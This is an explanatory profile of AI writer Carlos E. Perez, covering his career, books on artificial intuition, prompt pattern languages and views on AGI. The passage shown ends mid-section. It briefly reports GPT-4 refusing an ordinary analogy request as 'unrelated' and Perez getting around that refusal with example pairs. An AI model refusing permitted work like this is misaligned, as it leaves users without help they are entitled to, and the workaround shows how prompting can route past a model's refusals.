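# Carlos E. Perez: career, books and public views of the founder of Intuition Machine

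## Who is Carlos E. Perez, and how did he become known?

Carlos E. Perez is a software architect who writes about artificial intelligence under the name Intuition Machine. He publishes essays on Medium, sells self-published books, and posts on X as @IntuitMachine. People read him for his commentary on new research papers and for his argument, which he has made since at least early 2017, that today's neural networks resemble human intuition more than human logic. He says he came to the subject after more than twenty years of building software for companies and government agencies.

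Deep learning, one of four terms that come up throughout his work, is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, whose behaviour comes from data rather than hand-written rules. To build a program that recognises cats, an engineer gives the network many labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the network's connections until its answers are mostly right. Researchers had worked with neural networks for decades, but deep learning became widely used only once they had fast graphics processors and very large datasets.

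A large language model is a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next. A model that does this well enough can also answer questions, write and follow instructions. Perez heavily used one such model, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend and value.

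### Education and software career

Nearly everything known about Perez's working life before 2016 comes from a single unsigned profile on a professional networking site, me.sh's *Carlos Perez*. It reads as though a program wrote it from a résumé, with "esteemed" employers, results that always "exceeded expectations", and a closing list of unanswered questions about him. Perez probably supplied the facts himself, since people write their own résumés, but no employer or university confirms them on the profile, so the following is best taken as self-description.

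Perez first studied physics at the University of the Philippines and later earned a master's degree in computer science at the University of Massachusetts Lowell. The profile lists no physics degree, so he may have changed subjects. He has worked in software since 1993, but the profile gives no other dates, so the order of his jobs is uncertain.

Perez worked at IBM in the Internet Division and at T.J. Watson Research, the company's best-known laboratory. The Watson laboratory has a long history in AI, but the profile lists no job title or project for him there, and nothing in it connects his time at IBM with neural networks.

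In the private sector, Perez was also head architect at a venture-backed start-up that made optimisation software for business-to-business exchanges, which are online markets where companies trade with one another. Optimisation in such a market usually means finding the combination of bids and offers that gives the best overall result. He was also principal architect and director for a mobile phone product with parental controls, a project manager at the telephone company Sprint, and an architect at Frequentis, which makes communication systems for air traffic control.

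According to his me.sh profile, Perez has consulted for several US federal agencies, including the National Cancer Institute, the Social Security Administration and the Department of Education, where he was a senior architect. The profile also lists Fannie Mae as one of these agencies, but it is a mortgage company chartered by Congress. This is the kind of small error an automatic summary makes, and it is a reason not to rely on the profile's finer details.

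According to the profile, Perez holds several US patents, covering rule bases (collections of if-then rules that a program applies), the filtering of social websites, and parental controls for mobile phones. The last fits the phone product well. But the profile gives no patent numbers or titles, and Carlos Perez is a common name, so a search by name alone would turn up other people's inventions. This evidence is not enough to credit him with any particular patent.

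Before Intuition Machine, Perez wrote another blog, Manageability.org, which offered software advice to beginners and professionals. He was therefore already used to explaining technical matters to programmers when he turned to deep learning. In *Carlos Perez on A Pattern Language for Generative AI*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show podcast from the GPT-4 period, he described himself as a long-standing admirer of design patterns. These are named, reusable solutions to recurring problems in software design, an idea that programmers borrowed from the architect Christopher Alexander. When Perez began to write about neural networks, he was working on a book to be called *Design Patterns for Deep Learning*. He wanted to catalogue what practitioners were doing, much as software engineers had done with their own techniques a generation earlier.

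### Intuition Machine, the company

Jim Rutt and the career profile both call Perez a co-founder of Intuition Machine. The other founder appears to be Marc B. Ira, a former portfolio manager who had run a society of investment professionals in Connecticut and retrained as a programmer at a coding bootcamp in 2015. Ira's entry on The Org, a site of company organisation charts, dates the founding to 2016 (*Marc B. Ira*). Perez's own writing fits the date, since by December 2016 he was inviting readers to leave an email address at intuitionmachine.com if they wanted help with deep learning.

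The company set out to sell that help to large organisations. Its pitch, recorded in the business database Motherbase, was for solutions that let enterprises use deep learning. The product was still in development, and the founders were looking for partnerships with vendors and system integrators (firms that assemble and install software for big customers). The same entry gives a staff range of two to ten, with an estimate of two, which may only count the founders.

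It is less clear what the company delivered. According to The Org, Ira interviewed companies and signed them up for the Roadmap-to-AI programme, which implies that some businesses took part, but the entry names none of them. Motherbase links the company to Google, Tesla, United Airlines and the start-up investor Y Combinator, but nothing there shows that they are clients. The database records tweets and articles that link one organisation to another, and people who comment on AI news often mention Google and Tesla.

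The company's clearest product is *The Deep Learning AI Playbook* (2017), which Perez published through CreateSpace, then Amazon's self-publishing service. He wrote it for managers who had heard that deep learning was important but could not see how to make money from it. The book's Gumroad sales page lists the company's address for wholesale orders. The book includes a planning tool called the Deep Learning Canvas, case studies, and chapters on redesigning a business around deep learning. It looks much like a consultant's method in book form. I think the company was a two-person consultancy that also published, and that people remember it for its publishing.

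Perez's company, Intuition Machine, is easy to confuse with Intuition Machines, Inc., a much larger firm that makes hCaptcha, the test that asks website visitors to prove they are human. The larger firm says it has staff in more than 38 countries, and the network company Cloudflare chose its service to protect over 25 million customer sites. It states in its website footer that it is "Not associated with Carlos E. Perez or Intuition Machine Inc." Even Rutt, who knows Perez, added the "s" to the company's name when he introduced him. Any claim that Perez's company has hundreds of millions of users is almost certainly about Intuition Machines, Inc.

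### The essays

Perez first reached a wide audience through essays in a Medium publication that shares his company's name. Other sites republished them. An early success was *Why Deep Learning is Radically Different From Machine Learning* (2016), which the popular data science site KDnuggets reposted and where it carries a "Gold Blog" badge.

The essay first distinguishes three terms that business readers were confusing. Artificial intelligence is the whole field, machine learning is the part of it in which programs learn from data, and deep learning grew out of one machine learning technique, the neural network. Perez then disputes a view he had met among machine learning practitioners, that deep learning was just the old neural network with more layers, more data and faster chips. He accepts the point about data and chips but argues that this view overlooks how many new techniques had developed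 around the networks, and how freely engineers could now combine them into larger systems that still learn as a whole.

As evidence, Perez cited two specialists. Chris Manning, who works on language processing, had described deep learning as a tsunami hitting his field's main conferences in 2015. Nicholas Paragios, who works on computer vision, had wondered whether it might leave academic vision research with little to do. Perez contrasted their comments with the advisory firm Gartner's August 2016 chart of emerging technologies. The chart left out deep learning, which he called a travesty.

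He was right on the main point, and the large language models that followed are themselves deep learning. His own quotations show that many others shared this view. His contribution was to tell managers and programmers, in strong language, what researchers already knew. He was also candid about the state of the craft, which he compared to alchemy that might one day become chemistry.

The essay also served as advertising. It closes with the company's web address and a Facebook group on deep learning patterns, and the short biography underneath describes Perez as a software developer working on a book that supplies the ideas for his posts. Two months later, KDnuggets ran *Deep Learning, Artificial Intuition and the Quest for AGI* (2017) with the same biography, bringing his argument about intuition to the same readers. The sales page for the *Playbook*, in turn, sends buyers to the Medium publication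 to hear a section on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

Perez also posted the 2016 essay *Why Deep Learning is Radically Different from Machine Learning* on LinkedIn, and a blogger on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, translated that version. This suggests that Perez's early essays were reaching new readers, though a single translation is weak evidence.

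### The X account

Many people now first encounter Perez on X, as Jim Rutt did. Rutt recalled on The Jim Rutt Show that he found Perez's commentary there, which pointed to interesting machine learning papers, and soon afterwards read *Artificial Intuition*, Perez's book setting out his theory. The two exchanged messages on the site before the interview. Rutt also recommended Perez's Medium essays, though he found them uneven.

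Besides papers and commentary, Perez posts tables that he makes with language models, using a method he explained to Rutt. He has GPT-4 compare two or more concepts along several dimensions, one to a column. He builds each table one column at a time, checking that the new column works before using the result as the starting point for the next request. If he labels the columns with letters and the rows with numbers, as in a spreadsheet, he can ask the model to expand a single cell.

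Perez said he preferred this to a string of separate questions because entries in one table constrain one another, which keeps the answers comparable. Working a column at a time also resembles chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. That technique made models of that generation more likely to solve hard problems.

Rutt had picked up the trick from the feed and used it constantly. For example, he would ask GPT-4 to compare anarchism, nineteenth-century Marxism and Game B, a set of ideas for reorganising society, choosing about seven aspects that best told them apart and filling in every cell of a table. He would then add another aspect, such as monetary theory. He thought the results were surprisingly good, though sometimes banal until he asked for more detail. Neither man mentioned that guesses and well-established facts look the same in a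 table, so a reader scrolling past cannot tell which cells anyone has checked.

Perez also uses the account to try out ideas. He once asked there whether anybody had written a pattern language for prompting, meaning a connected set of named techniques for instructing a language model. The question led to his own book on the subject.

A researcher can follow @IntuitMachine to find new papers early and still reject everything Perez says about intuition.

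## Why did he call deep learning "artificial intuition"?

Perez called deep learning "artificial intuition" because a trained network recognises things without following rules that anyone wrote down, much as people do when they judge by instinct. Monica Anderson, an independent AI researcher, was already using the phrase when Perez made it the theme of an essay in February 2017 and then of a book.

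### The design patterns project

In 2016 Perez was writing an online book on design patterns, which he hoped would make network design more systematic. In an extract that Data Science Central reposted, he complained that everybody had their own "black-magic methods" and said he wanted the field to work towards something like a periodic table.

His remedy was a pattern language in Christopher Alexander's sense. Each entry would describe a recurring problem and alternative solutions, giving engineers a shared vocabulary for discussing their designs. The planned chapters covered kinds of model, ways to add memory, training methods and how to run finished networks. Perez also promised an ambitious mathematical framework built from category theory, information geometry, game theory and other fields. The outline ends with headings such as "Parking Lot" and "Blockchain", so the book was probably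 closer to a working notebook than a finished text.

In another extract on Data Science Central, Perez explained why he preferred "pattern language" to the usual "design patterns". He thought deep learning was too young for anyone to know which of its techniques were fundamental, and that a true design patterns book might have to wait. *Machine Learning Design Patterns*, a later book from Google Research, claims in its abstract that nobody had yet collected proven patterns for machine learning, which either overlooks Perez's project or excludes it as unproven.

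Only one research paper is known to mention the project. *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Design Patterns* (Smith and Topin, 2016), also inspired by Alexander, drew fourteen patterns from published image-recognition networks. Smith and Topin wrote that they knew of little recent guidance on design choices, but added in a footnote that they had learned of an online book on the subject after submitting the paper. They gave its web address without naming Perez. His book was therefore online by November 2016, and two specialists had noticed it, though too late for it to influence their work.

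Smith and Topin also tested their patterns, while Perez's outline shows no sign that he tested his. They started from an existing network that scored 93.4% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Three new designs based on their patterns scored between 90.7% and 92.6%, though one did slightly better than the original on a harder set of photographs. The experiments were preliminary, but they suggest that an elegant pattern may not improve a network.

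### The February 2017 essay

Perez begins his KDnuggets essay on artificial intuition with dual process theory, which holds that people think in two ways. One is fast and automatic, as when a child points at an animal and says "doggie". The other is slow and deliberate, as when someone does long division. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made these famous as System 1 and System 2.

Perez then divides AI in the same way. Classical AI, which relies on explicit rules and logic, had mostly automated deliberate thought. Deep learning behaves more like intuitive thought. A network can label a photograph of a dog without being given a definition of one. In Perez's words, humanity had "luckily stumbled upon" artificial intuition.

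Finally, he argued that intuition emerges when many simple parts interact, and that nobody can design it from the top down. He thought existing mathematics was poorly suited to emergent collective behaviour, time and reasoning about reasoning. He preferred that engineers carry on by experiment rather than wait for better mathematics.

Perez bases his argument on a resemblance between deep learning and human intuition. He offers no experiment comparing networks with people, and he does not say which features of intuition a machine would need for the term to apply.

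### What he took from Monica Anderson

Anderson supplied the argument against top-down design. By her own account in *Monica Anderson Biography*, she has worked on machine understanding of language since 2001 and has blogged about artificial intuition since 2007. Perez reports her view that reductionism was leading AI astray. By reductionist methods she means those that aim for the best possible answer, all the answers, the same result every time, and a result people can understand. She thinks methods with these requirements cannot produce intuition.

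Anderson's alternative is what she calls "model-free" methods, such as trial and error, table lookup, mindless copying and remembering failures. It matters to her that none of these is intelligent by itself, because anyone who builds an intelligent system from intelligent components still has to explain the components.

That is true, but it does not favour neural networks over logic, because an old rule-based program also consists of unintelligent parts, such as single if-then rules. Deep learning is also an awkward example of a method that does not seek the best answer, since training reduces a measure of error as far as it can.

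Perez agrees with Anderson about simple parts but prefers the term "localized models". His test is whether each part can act on local information alone. He admits that deep learning fails this test. In stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, the program measures the error in the final output and sends corrections back through all the layers, so the adjustment to each connection depends on how the whole network performed. Perez expected that modular systems, made of several networks, would relax this requirement. In mainstream practice, however, today's large models are still trained by sending corrections back through the whole network.

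Anderson's own design fits Perez's principle better than deep learning does. It uses what she calls neural Darwinism instead of gradient descent. She reports that a laptop running her system learns enough English syntax in under five minutes to get every answer right on a simple classification test of her own. But she keeps the design a trade secret, has no academic publications, and had not yet got it to generate language when she wrote the biography in about 2024. Her approach therefore has much less public evidence behind it than deep learning, which Perez chose on the sensible ground that it was the only artificial intuition known to work very well.

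### The Game of Life and the "accidental discovery"

Perez illustrates emergence with the Game of Life, a set of rules that the mathematician John Conway devised for a grid of cells. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. These rules produce "spaceships", small patterns that travel across the grid, although none of the rules is about movement.

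Perez suggests that AI might be in the same position. Researchers may already have all the building blocks of AGI without knowing how to arrange them, or they may lack a mechanism that nobody has found. Either way, progress is hard to predict, and he concludes that AGI may be one accidental discovery away.

He overstates the mystery. Anyone can follow a spaceship step by step and see why it moves. Predicting what an arbitrary starting pattern will do is hard, but enthusiasts have found many of the larger spaceships by deliberate computer search. The comparison supports his claim that progress is unpredictable. It gives no reason to think that AGI is near, because researchers who can't predict the next discovery also can't tell how many more they need.

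### Does "intuition" explain anything?

Perez's term could be criticized as just a grander name for pattern recognition. The idea that intuition is pattern recognition is much older than his essay. Herbert Simon, a founder of classical AI, wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Pedwell (2023), in *Intuition as a "trained thing"*, traces this view to work such as a 1973 study of chess by Simon and William Chase. Strong players in the study could reproduce a board after looking at it for five seconds. Simon attributed this to their seeing about half a dozen familiar patterns where a beginner would see 25 separate pieces.

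If Simon was right, calling deep learning intuition means that it is good at recognition, which was well known in the field by 2017. The label does not explain why a network with many layers learns so well. Simon's work also complicates Perez's history, because it shows that classical AI had not overlooked intuition. Simon hoped to catalogue the patterns that experts use and put them into programs. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, his long-standing opponent, replied that a computer without a body could not have intuition.

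Comparing deep learning to intuition is more useful when it draws on what psychologists know about intuition. The computer scientist Fabrizio Falchi made the same comparison in January 2019, apparently independently. He started from a question that Kahneman and another psychologist, Gary Klein, had tried to answer together: when can people trust expert intuition? They agreed that the expert needs long practice in an environment regular enough to be predictable. Falchi applied both conditions to deep learning. A network needs many training examples, and these must resemble the cases it will later be used on. A manager who thinks of a network as an expert with good instincts will therefore know to ask what it was trained on. Perez does not draw this lesson in his essay, though it follows easily from his comparison.

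Johanssen and Wang object that human intuition is much more than recognition. In *Artificial Intuition in Tech Journalism on AI*, they examined 29 online articles, quoted Perez's essay, and called its equation of humans and machines "simplistic". They prefer a psychoanalytic view, in which a person's hunches come from their individual life and unconscious mind. This objection matters less if Perez was comparing only what people and networks do, as his claim that the systems "exhibit behavior that appears biological" suggests. Their worry about accountability is harder to answer. People don't expect an intuition to come with reasons, so a company could use the word to excuse a system it cannot explain, and Anderson's list of reductionist demands includes transparency.

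### Models that reason step by step

Perez's comparison of deep learning to intuition has held up better than his division between logical and intuitive AI. Since 2024, companies have trained large language models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models try an approach, check it and start again if it fails. If a machine can think deliberately at all, these neural networks do, so deep learning cannot be only the intuitive half of the mind.

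A defender of Perez could reply that a language model still predicts each word quickly, so its slow thinking consists of many fast steps. This fits his view that complex abilities emerge from simple parts, but it gives up the strict division between rational classical AI and intuitive deep learning. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had already combined the two approaches. As Falchi points out, its neural networks suggested promising moves and a conventional search procedure chose among them. Perez knew that the two kinds of thought had to work together, since both of his books include a section called "Coordinating Rationality and Intuition".

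Some engineers still distinguish intuition from slow reasoning, treating them as two ways of using a neural network. In *Bongard*, Ding, Jin and Ji (2026) describe a model built specifically for what they call machine intuition. A program sends it a situation, a question and the possible answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. Short requests take about 36 milliseconds. On a public test of 23,900 decisions, it was right 78% of the time and came fourth of 61 systems. Developers use models of this kind to make quick judgements inside larger programs, such as choosing a software agent's next action.

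### The abilities he thought were missing

In 2017 Perez listed several things that deep learning did poorly or could not yet do. Most of the list is now out of date.

Unsupervised learning means learning from unlabelled data. Perez said researchers did not yet understand it well, and he equated it with predictive learning. That was a good guess, because large language models get most of their knowledge by predicting the next piece of ordinary text. Multitask learning has also become routine, and the same model can translate a letter, summarise a report and write a program.

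Transfer learning means reusing what a model learned on one task to help with another. He listed it alongside domain adaptation, which means carrying a skill over to a different kind of data. Developers now do this routinely. Ding and colleagues, for example, built their model by adapting one that Google had already trained on text and images, which took about 85 hours on a single graphics processor.

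Continual learning, the ability to learn new things without losing old ones, is the item that has held up best. A language model can pick up a writing style from a few examples in a prompt, but it does not retain that style after the conversation ends. To change the model itself, developers normally have to train it again.

Perez had thought it equally likely that the missing abilities would emerge from existing building blocks or that someone would discover new mechanisms by accident. What happened was closer to the first possibility. Researchers invented an important new network design, the transformer, in 2017, but they did so deliberately, and much of the later progress came from training similar networks on far more data.

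### The two books

Perez's first book was *The Deep Learning AI Playbook*, and his second was *Artificial Intuition* (2018), which he describes as a spin-off from his "previous book", the *Playbook*. The *Playbook* has a 2017 copyright. A Taiwanese bookseller dates *Artificial Intuition* to 15 January 2018, but also names W. W. Norton as the publisher, which is almost certainly a mistake. On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt reversed the order, introducing *Artificial Intuition* as the early book and saying that the *Playbook* followed it.

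The gap was short. Perez must have finished both books after October 2017, because both have a section on AlphaGo Zero, which its developers announced that month. His statement that he wrote *Artificial Intuition* in 2017 is consistent with the January date.

The *Playbook* was a business book with sections on hiring and on treating data as an asset, but it also had a chapter on intuition and cognitive bias. Perez described *Artificial Intuition* as closer to popular science, with no practical advice and more room for speculation. For example, the chapter "The Learning Universe" covers the holographic principle, imaginary numbers, sand piles and the origins of life. In a second description of the book, on a Romanian bookseller's site, Perez calls the idea of deep learning as intuition "an extremely compelling narrative" and a solid mental model for thinking about deep learning's effects.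 That claim is modest and easier to defend than the idea that networks and brains work alike.

The books overlap heavily. About half of the roughly seventy section headings in *Artificial Intuition* also appear in the contents list of the *Playbook* on Gumroad, including those on regulation and beneficial AI. The text under those headings may differ, but it makes sense for anyone who owns one book to compare the lists before buying the other. Some of the material, such as the section on AlphaGo Zero, also appeared on his blog.

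Rutt liked *Artificial Intuition*. He called it "actually a quite interesting book" and said that it had stuck with him.

### Did *Artificial Intuition* predict generative AI?

On the sales page for *Artificial Intuition*, Perez now calls it one of the very few books to have predicted the generative AI revolution. He says that he wrote in it about two of the most important developments behind that revolution. One is the zero-shot ability of language models, which lets them do a task from an instruction, without worked examples. The other is the reversible diffusion model. Engineers train one by adding noise to pictures little by little and teaching a network to undo each step. The network can then start from pure noise and produce a new picture.

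The contents list does not settle the claim, because no heading mentions language models or diffusion. The section "Non-Equilibrium Information Dynamics" might discuss diffusion, since the method borrows from non-equilibrium physics. "Learning to Communicate" or "Generalization" might cover zero-shot learning. Perez quotes neither passage on the sales page, and no free excerpt seems to contain them.

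Diffusion models were already public research before he finished the book. In March 2017 one of their inventors, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, gave a talk on them. His slides, *Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2017), cover running a diffusion process backwards in time, the derivation of the model and experimental results. If Perez did write about the method that year, he deserves credit for noticing something that few people outside the field had. It would be a prediction only if he also said that such models would become important, which a reader with a copy of the book could quickly check.

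## What did he write once language models arrived?

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Perez returned to the idea behind his 2016 design patterns project and applied it to prompting. He had GPT-4 draft most of the material. By 1 June he was discussing the finished book on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, in *EP 187 Carlos Perez on A Pattern Language for Generative AI* (2023). He has since written more pattern books and a theory of thinking that he named after quaternions, a kind of four-part number.

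### Pattern languages

Christopher Alexander and his colleagues wrote *A Pattern Language* (1977), a guide of 253 patterns for designing towns, buildings and rooms. In one pattern, they observe that people tend to avoid rooms that get daylight from only one side, and they tell architects to give every room windows on at least two. Each pattern refers to larger patterns that it helps complete and smaller ones that fill in its details, so a designer can combine patterns much as a speaker combines words.

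Programmers took up the idea in the late 1980s. Their best-known collection is *Design Patterns* (1994), whose four authors became known as the Gang of Four. It has 23 patterns in three groups. *GO4 Taxonomy*, a more recent pattern language for AI engineering, lists these groups as creational, structural and behavioural. The "observer" pattern, for instance, lets one part of a program notify others when it changes, so that a chart redraws itself when someone edits a number. Programmers who know the name can suggest an observer to each other without explaining the whole design.

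By early 2023, users of language models had found many tricks by trial and error but had names for few of them. *A Prompt Pattern Catalog to Enhance Prompt Engineering with ChatGPT* (White, Fu and colleagues, 2023) applied the format of software design patterns to prompts before Perez did, in February, a month before GPT-4 came out. Perez's book used the same format, but he took the new step of asking the model for the patterns.

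### How he made the book with GPT-4

Perez described the process on The Jim Rutt Show. He first asked GPT-4 what a pattern language was, and it gave a correct explanation. It could also reproduce the usual template for a pattern, which includes a name, a context, the competing needs that a solution has to balance, and some examples. He then asked for patterns of prompting, got ten, and kept asking for ten more until GPT-4 began to repeat itself at about 70. He added others that he thought it was unlikely to produce, and Rutt put the total at 100.

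Perez then asked GPT-4 to sort the patterns into categories, but he found its scheme dull and made his own. PromptLayer, a company that sells tools for managing prompts, describes a similar difficulty in *Can ChatGPT Mine Software Patterns*, a summary of related research. ChatGPT drew some useful patterns from examples, but others were too generic, and a human expert had to refine them.

Perez also had to copy the text into a Word document and format it by hand. He regretted this because he had wanted the book, subtitled *A Self-Generating GPT-4 Blueprint*, to be one that could update itself.

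He told Rutt that he had eight categories, but he listed nine and later in the conversation discussed a tenth, modularity, so ten is probably the right number. He placed the recombinational patterns, eighth on his list, in chapter nine, which fits a book with an introduction followed by one chapter per category.

| Category | What the prompts do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Creational | Start a new piece of text | Give sample inputs and outputs for the model to imitate |
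| Transformational | Change existing text | Summarise a long email thread in a paragraph |
| Coherence | Keep something constant across requests | Send a description of a chatbot's personality with every message |
| Explainability | Present a subject in a different way | Have Einstein and Newton discuss gravity |
| Procedural | Set out steps to follow | Explain a joke in stages, from the set-up to the twist |
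| Composite | Work on a whole collection at once | Write an essay question for each event in a table |
| Corrective | Find and fix mistakes | List the logical gaps in an essay |
| Recombinational | Combine ideas in new ways | Look at plastic waste from six assigned viewpoints |
| Variational | Bring out contrasts | Explain a term from linguistics in the vocabulary of psychology |
| Modularity | Connect the model to other software | Let the model decide when to use a web browser |

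Perez and Rutt discussed at some length how a language model following one of the procedural patterns can keep track of its place when its connections do not change while it answers. Perez compared it to functional programming, in which a program has no changing variables and passes each result on as the input to the next step. A language model can do something similar, since each step it writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next.

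Perez also guessed that GPT-4 had fewer than 100 layers, because it could not work through more than 100 steps of a program. OpenAI did not give the number in its GPT-4 report. The inference is weak, because the number of layers limits how much a model can compute before it produces the next word, but a model that writes down its intermediate results can continue for many more steps.

### Teaching a style by example

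Perez considered input-output pairs the most basic of the creational patterns, and people had used them since GPT-3. For example, a user may want sentences in the style of an unknown writer. Naming the writer won't help, because the model wasn't trained on her work, so the user gives it several plain sentences, each followed by the writer's version.

In an invented example, a user might write "The train was late", followed by "The train had grown fond of the last station", and then "It rained all day", followed by "The sky could not bring itself to leave." The user then adds "The shop was closed" and stops. A model trained to continue text will probably produce something like "The shop had gone to bed early", without any instruction to give feelings to objects, because the two pairs make such a sentence the most likely continuation.

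Rutt had found that examples helped in his own screenwriting program. The model put angle brackets around characters' names about 80% of the time when he only told it to, and about 95% of the time when he added examples. Perez said pairs could also get around some refusals. GPT-4 would decline to draw an analogy between two very different things on the grounds that they were unrelated, but it would complete the analogy if he gave it pairs. He could not remember the specific case, so this is only an anecdote.

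The book ends with exercises and longer "meditations", in which Perez combines several patterns. In one he asks whether a mind needs senses to be generally intelligent. He gave GPT-4 the names of seven properties of agency proposed by the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, and it filled a table with explanations and examples that he judged accurate. Some examples were about cells and others about people, so he had GPT-4 rewrite them until all were about human experience. After interviewing Mitchell, he learned that the table, which had looked complete, was missing an eighth property.

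### Could GPT-4 report its own abilities?

Perez believed that GPT-4 could, to some extent, introspect and describe its own abilities. It had rated itself on his scale of AI capabilities much as he would have. It then listed prompts, some of which looked impossible to him, and they worked when he tried them.

This shows the list was useful, but GPT-4 could have produced it without any self-knowledge. Most of its training text dated from before September 2021, and by then people had been sharing advice about prompting GPT-3 for over a year. Many of the other patterns are familiar workshop techniques with the word "prompt" added. Edward de Bono devised Six Thinking Hats, the source of Perez's six viewpoints in the table above, for group discussions. Neither Perez nor Rutt had heard of it, so it looked like a discovery. A model that can follow most written instructions can usually do such an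 exercise, whether or not it can inspect itself.

Perez's own comparisons support this simpler explanation. He put the same request to two other models, Bard and Claude. Claude had no access to GPT-4's internals, but it suggested the cloze prompt, in which the model fills in missing words, and GPT-4 could also do this. Perez also noticed that GPT-4 always got Alexander's fifteen properties of living structures and the chapters of *The Art of War* right, but invented details about less famous authors. Rutt thought this might depend on how often something appeared in the training text.

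White and colleagues use "flipped interaction" for a prompt pattern that makes the model question the user until it has the information it needs. In the version that Perez read out to Rutt, the user seems to ask the thoughtful questions, which is close to an ordinary conversation. If GPT-4 wrote that description from the name alone, it misdescribed something it could do well.

Later research sets a stricter standard for introspection. A model's report must depend on what is happening inside that model, not just on facts that any model trained on enough text could supply. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. They compared each model's answers about a sentence with the probabilities it assigned, and found no sign that models had special access to their own probabilities.

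In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that newer models have a limited ability to introspect. He inserted the internal activity associated with a concept into a running model, then asked whether it noticed anything unusual. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. So models can sometimes introspect on what is happening in them at that moment, but not reliably. Perez's list of skills is much weaker evidence, and he was probably wrong to see introspection in it.

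### Which patterns are out of date?

Users no longer have to ask reasoning models for a chain of thought. *Notes on the Deeplearning.ai Reasoning with o1 course* (2025) advises keeping prompts simple and leaving out "think step by step" when using o1, the reasoning model OpenAI introduced in 2024.

Few people now need to compress text either. The version of GPT-4 that Rutt used could take in about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, and he thought its writing lost coherence after about 2,000, so he had it shorten a film's plot by about two-thirds before sending it back with the next request. Many current models accept hundreds of thousands. Rutt also used a corrective prompt to repair badly formatted data, which worked about 90% of the time. Developers can now set many models to produce only valid formats.

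These patterns made up for weaknesses that developers have since reduced. Patterns that specify what the user wants have lasted better. Even a very capable model cannot infer an unknown author's style or the tone a company wants for its chatbot, so examples and standing instructions are still useful.

In 2023 OpenAI was introducing plugins, which let GPT-4 use outside services. Perez explained that each plugin's description went into the prompt, and GPT-4 used it to decide whether to call the service. He contrasted this with LangChain, a toolkit for writing programs that decide when to call the model. He thought putting the model in charge might make the whole system more intelligent. That was a good guess, because many of today's AI agents choose their own tools this way.

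### Later books

Perez's 2026 profile lists more pattern books on reasoning models, agents and skills. Agents are systems in which a language model plans a task and uses tools to carry it out, and skills are packaged instructions that an agent loads when needed. Others are writing pattern languages for the same field. *GO4 Taxonomy*, for example, has one category for how agents coordinate and another for safety, cost and governance.

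*Artificial Fluency* belongs to a different series, with *Artificial Intuition* and *Artificial Empathy*, his book about alignment. According to his biography for The Jim Rutt Show, his main interest is applying semiotics, the study of signs and their meanings, to deep learning. In *What Artificial Intuition Gets Right* (2026), BRIK64, a company promoting its own system for certifying software, explains that he uses "fluency" for completing patterns and producing plausible text or code, and "empathy" for modelling what is going on in someone else's mind.

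Perez sells several of his books on Gumroad, where authors upload files and set their own prices. Self-publishing suits a subject that changes every few months, because he can release a book as soon as he finishes it. But no publisher has to check it first, so errors such as the missing eighth property can easily get through.

### Quaternion Process Theory

Quaternion Process Theory (QPT) is Perez's attempt at a general account of thinking. On the sales page for Intuition Machine's *Quaternion Process Theory of Cognition*, he argues that people rely too much on "noun-thinking", which divides the world into fixed objects. For instance, someone who calls team communication a "problem" may look for a single fix, when it is an activity the team could gradually improve. The book's twelve chapters are meant to teach readers to work with paradoxes, hold several perspectives at once and think collectively.

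Perez credits the physicist David Bohm with the idea that reality consists of processes, not objects. Bohm distinguished the world of separate things that people see from a deeper "implicate order", in which everything is folded together. He illustrated this with a drop of ink in a jar of thick liquid. Turning the liquid slowly draws the ink out until it disappears, and turning it back makes the drop reappear. Bohm also experimented with a form of English built around verbs. Perez borrows Bohm's term when he promises access to the "implicate levels" of experience. But Bohm's physics, even if correct, would not show that thinking in verbs makes anyone more creative.

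The purpose of the quaternions is harder to see. A quaternion is a number written a + bi + cj + dk, where i² = j² = k² = ijk = −1. The order of multiplication matters, since ij = k but ji = −k. This makes quaternions useful for calculating rotations, because turning an object forwards and then sideways can leave it in a different position from turning it sideways first.

BRIK64 describes QPT as a set of four kinds of thought. Perez starts from the distinction between fast and slow thinking and adds one between fluency and empathy. The four kinds are fast fluency (recognising a pattern), slow fluency (doing mathematics), fast empathy (reading a social situation) and slow empathy (moral deliberation).

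A simple two-by-two grid would express all this. To use quaternions as mathematics, Perez would need a way to measure each kind of thought and a rule for what multiplying two of them means. The order of multiplication could matter, since someone who sympathises with a friend before judging him may reach a different verdict from someone who judges first. But there is no such rule in BRIK64's account or on the sales page, which advertises only a "practical notation", so the quaternions in both are a metaphor.

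BRIK64 says QPT helped it separate what its product should do from whether it does that correctly. This is evidence of influence, but BRIK64 was promoting its product and did not test the theory. BRIK64 also criticises Perez's proposal to check AI output by translating informal reasoning into formal proofs, arguing that one AI would only be agreeing with another. That objection is too broad, because an ordinary program can check a formal proof without using AI. It is harder to make sure that the formal statement means what the person intended.

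Some of QPT's claims would be easy to test. On the sales page, Perez promises an immediate boost to mental flexibility and creativity. A psychologist could teach QPT to one group and a conventional creativity course to another, then compare their results on standard tests. Perez cites no such trial there. A copy of the page stored in February 2026 showed 30 sales, at a minimum price of $5. That figure covers only one book in one shop, and Perez also sells books on Amazon.

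## What has he said about the path to AGI and about alignment?

Perez expects AGI to need new cognitive abilities, and he rejects the belief that it depends on massive computing power. His writing about alignment focuses mainly on empathy, the subject of a book he had not finished in 2023. More recently he has argued that people can get orderly work out of unpredictable AI systems by managing them, much as institutions manage people.

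### The capability levels

Perez has made two scales for tracking progress towards AGI. He calls the newer one a capability maturity model, a software management term for a scale that grades how well an organisation runs its projects.

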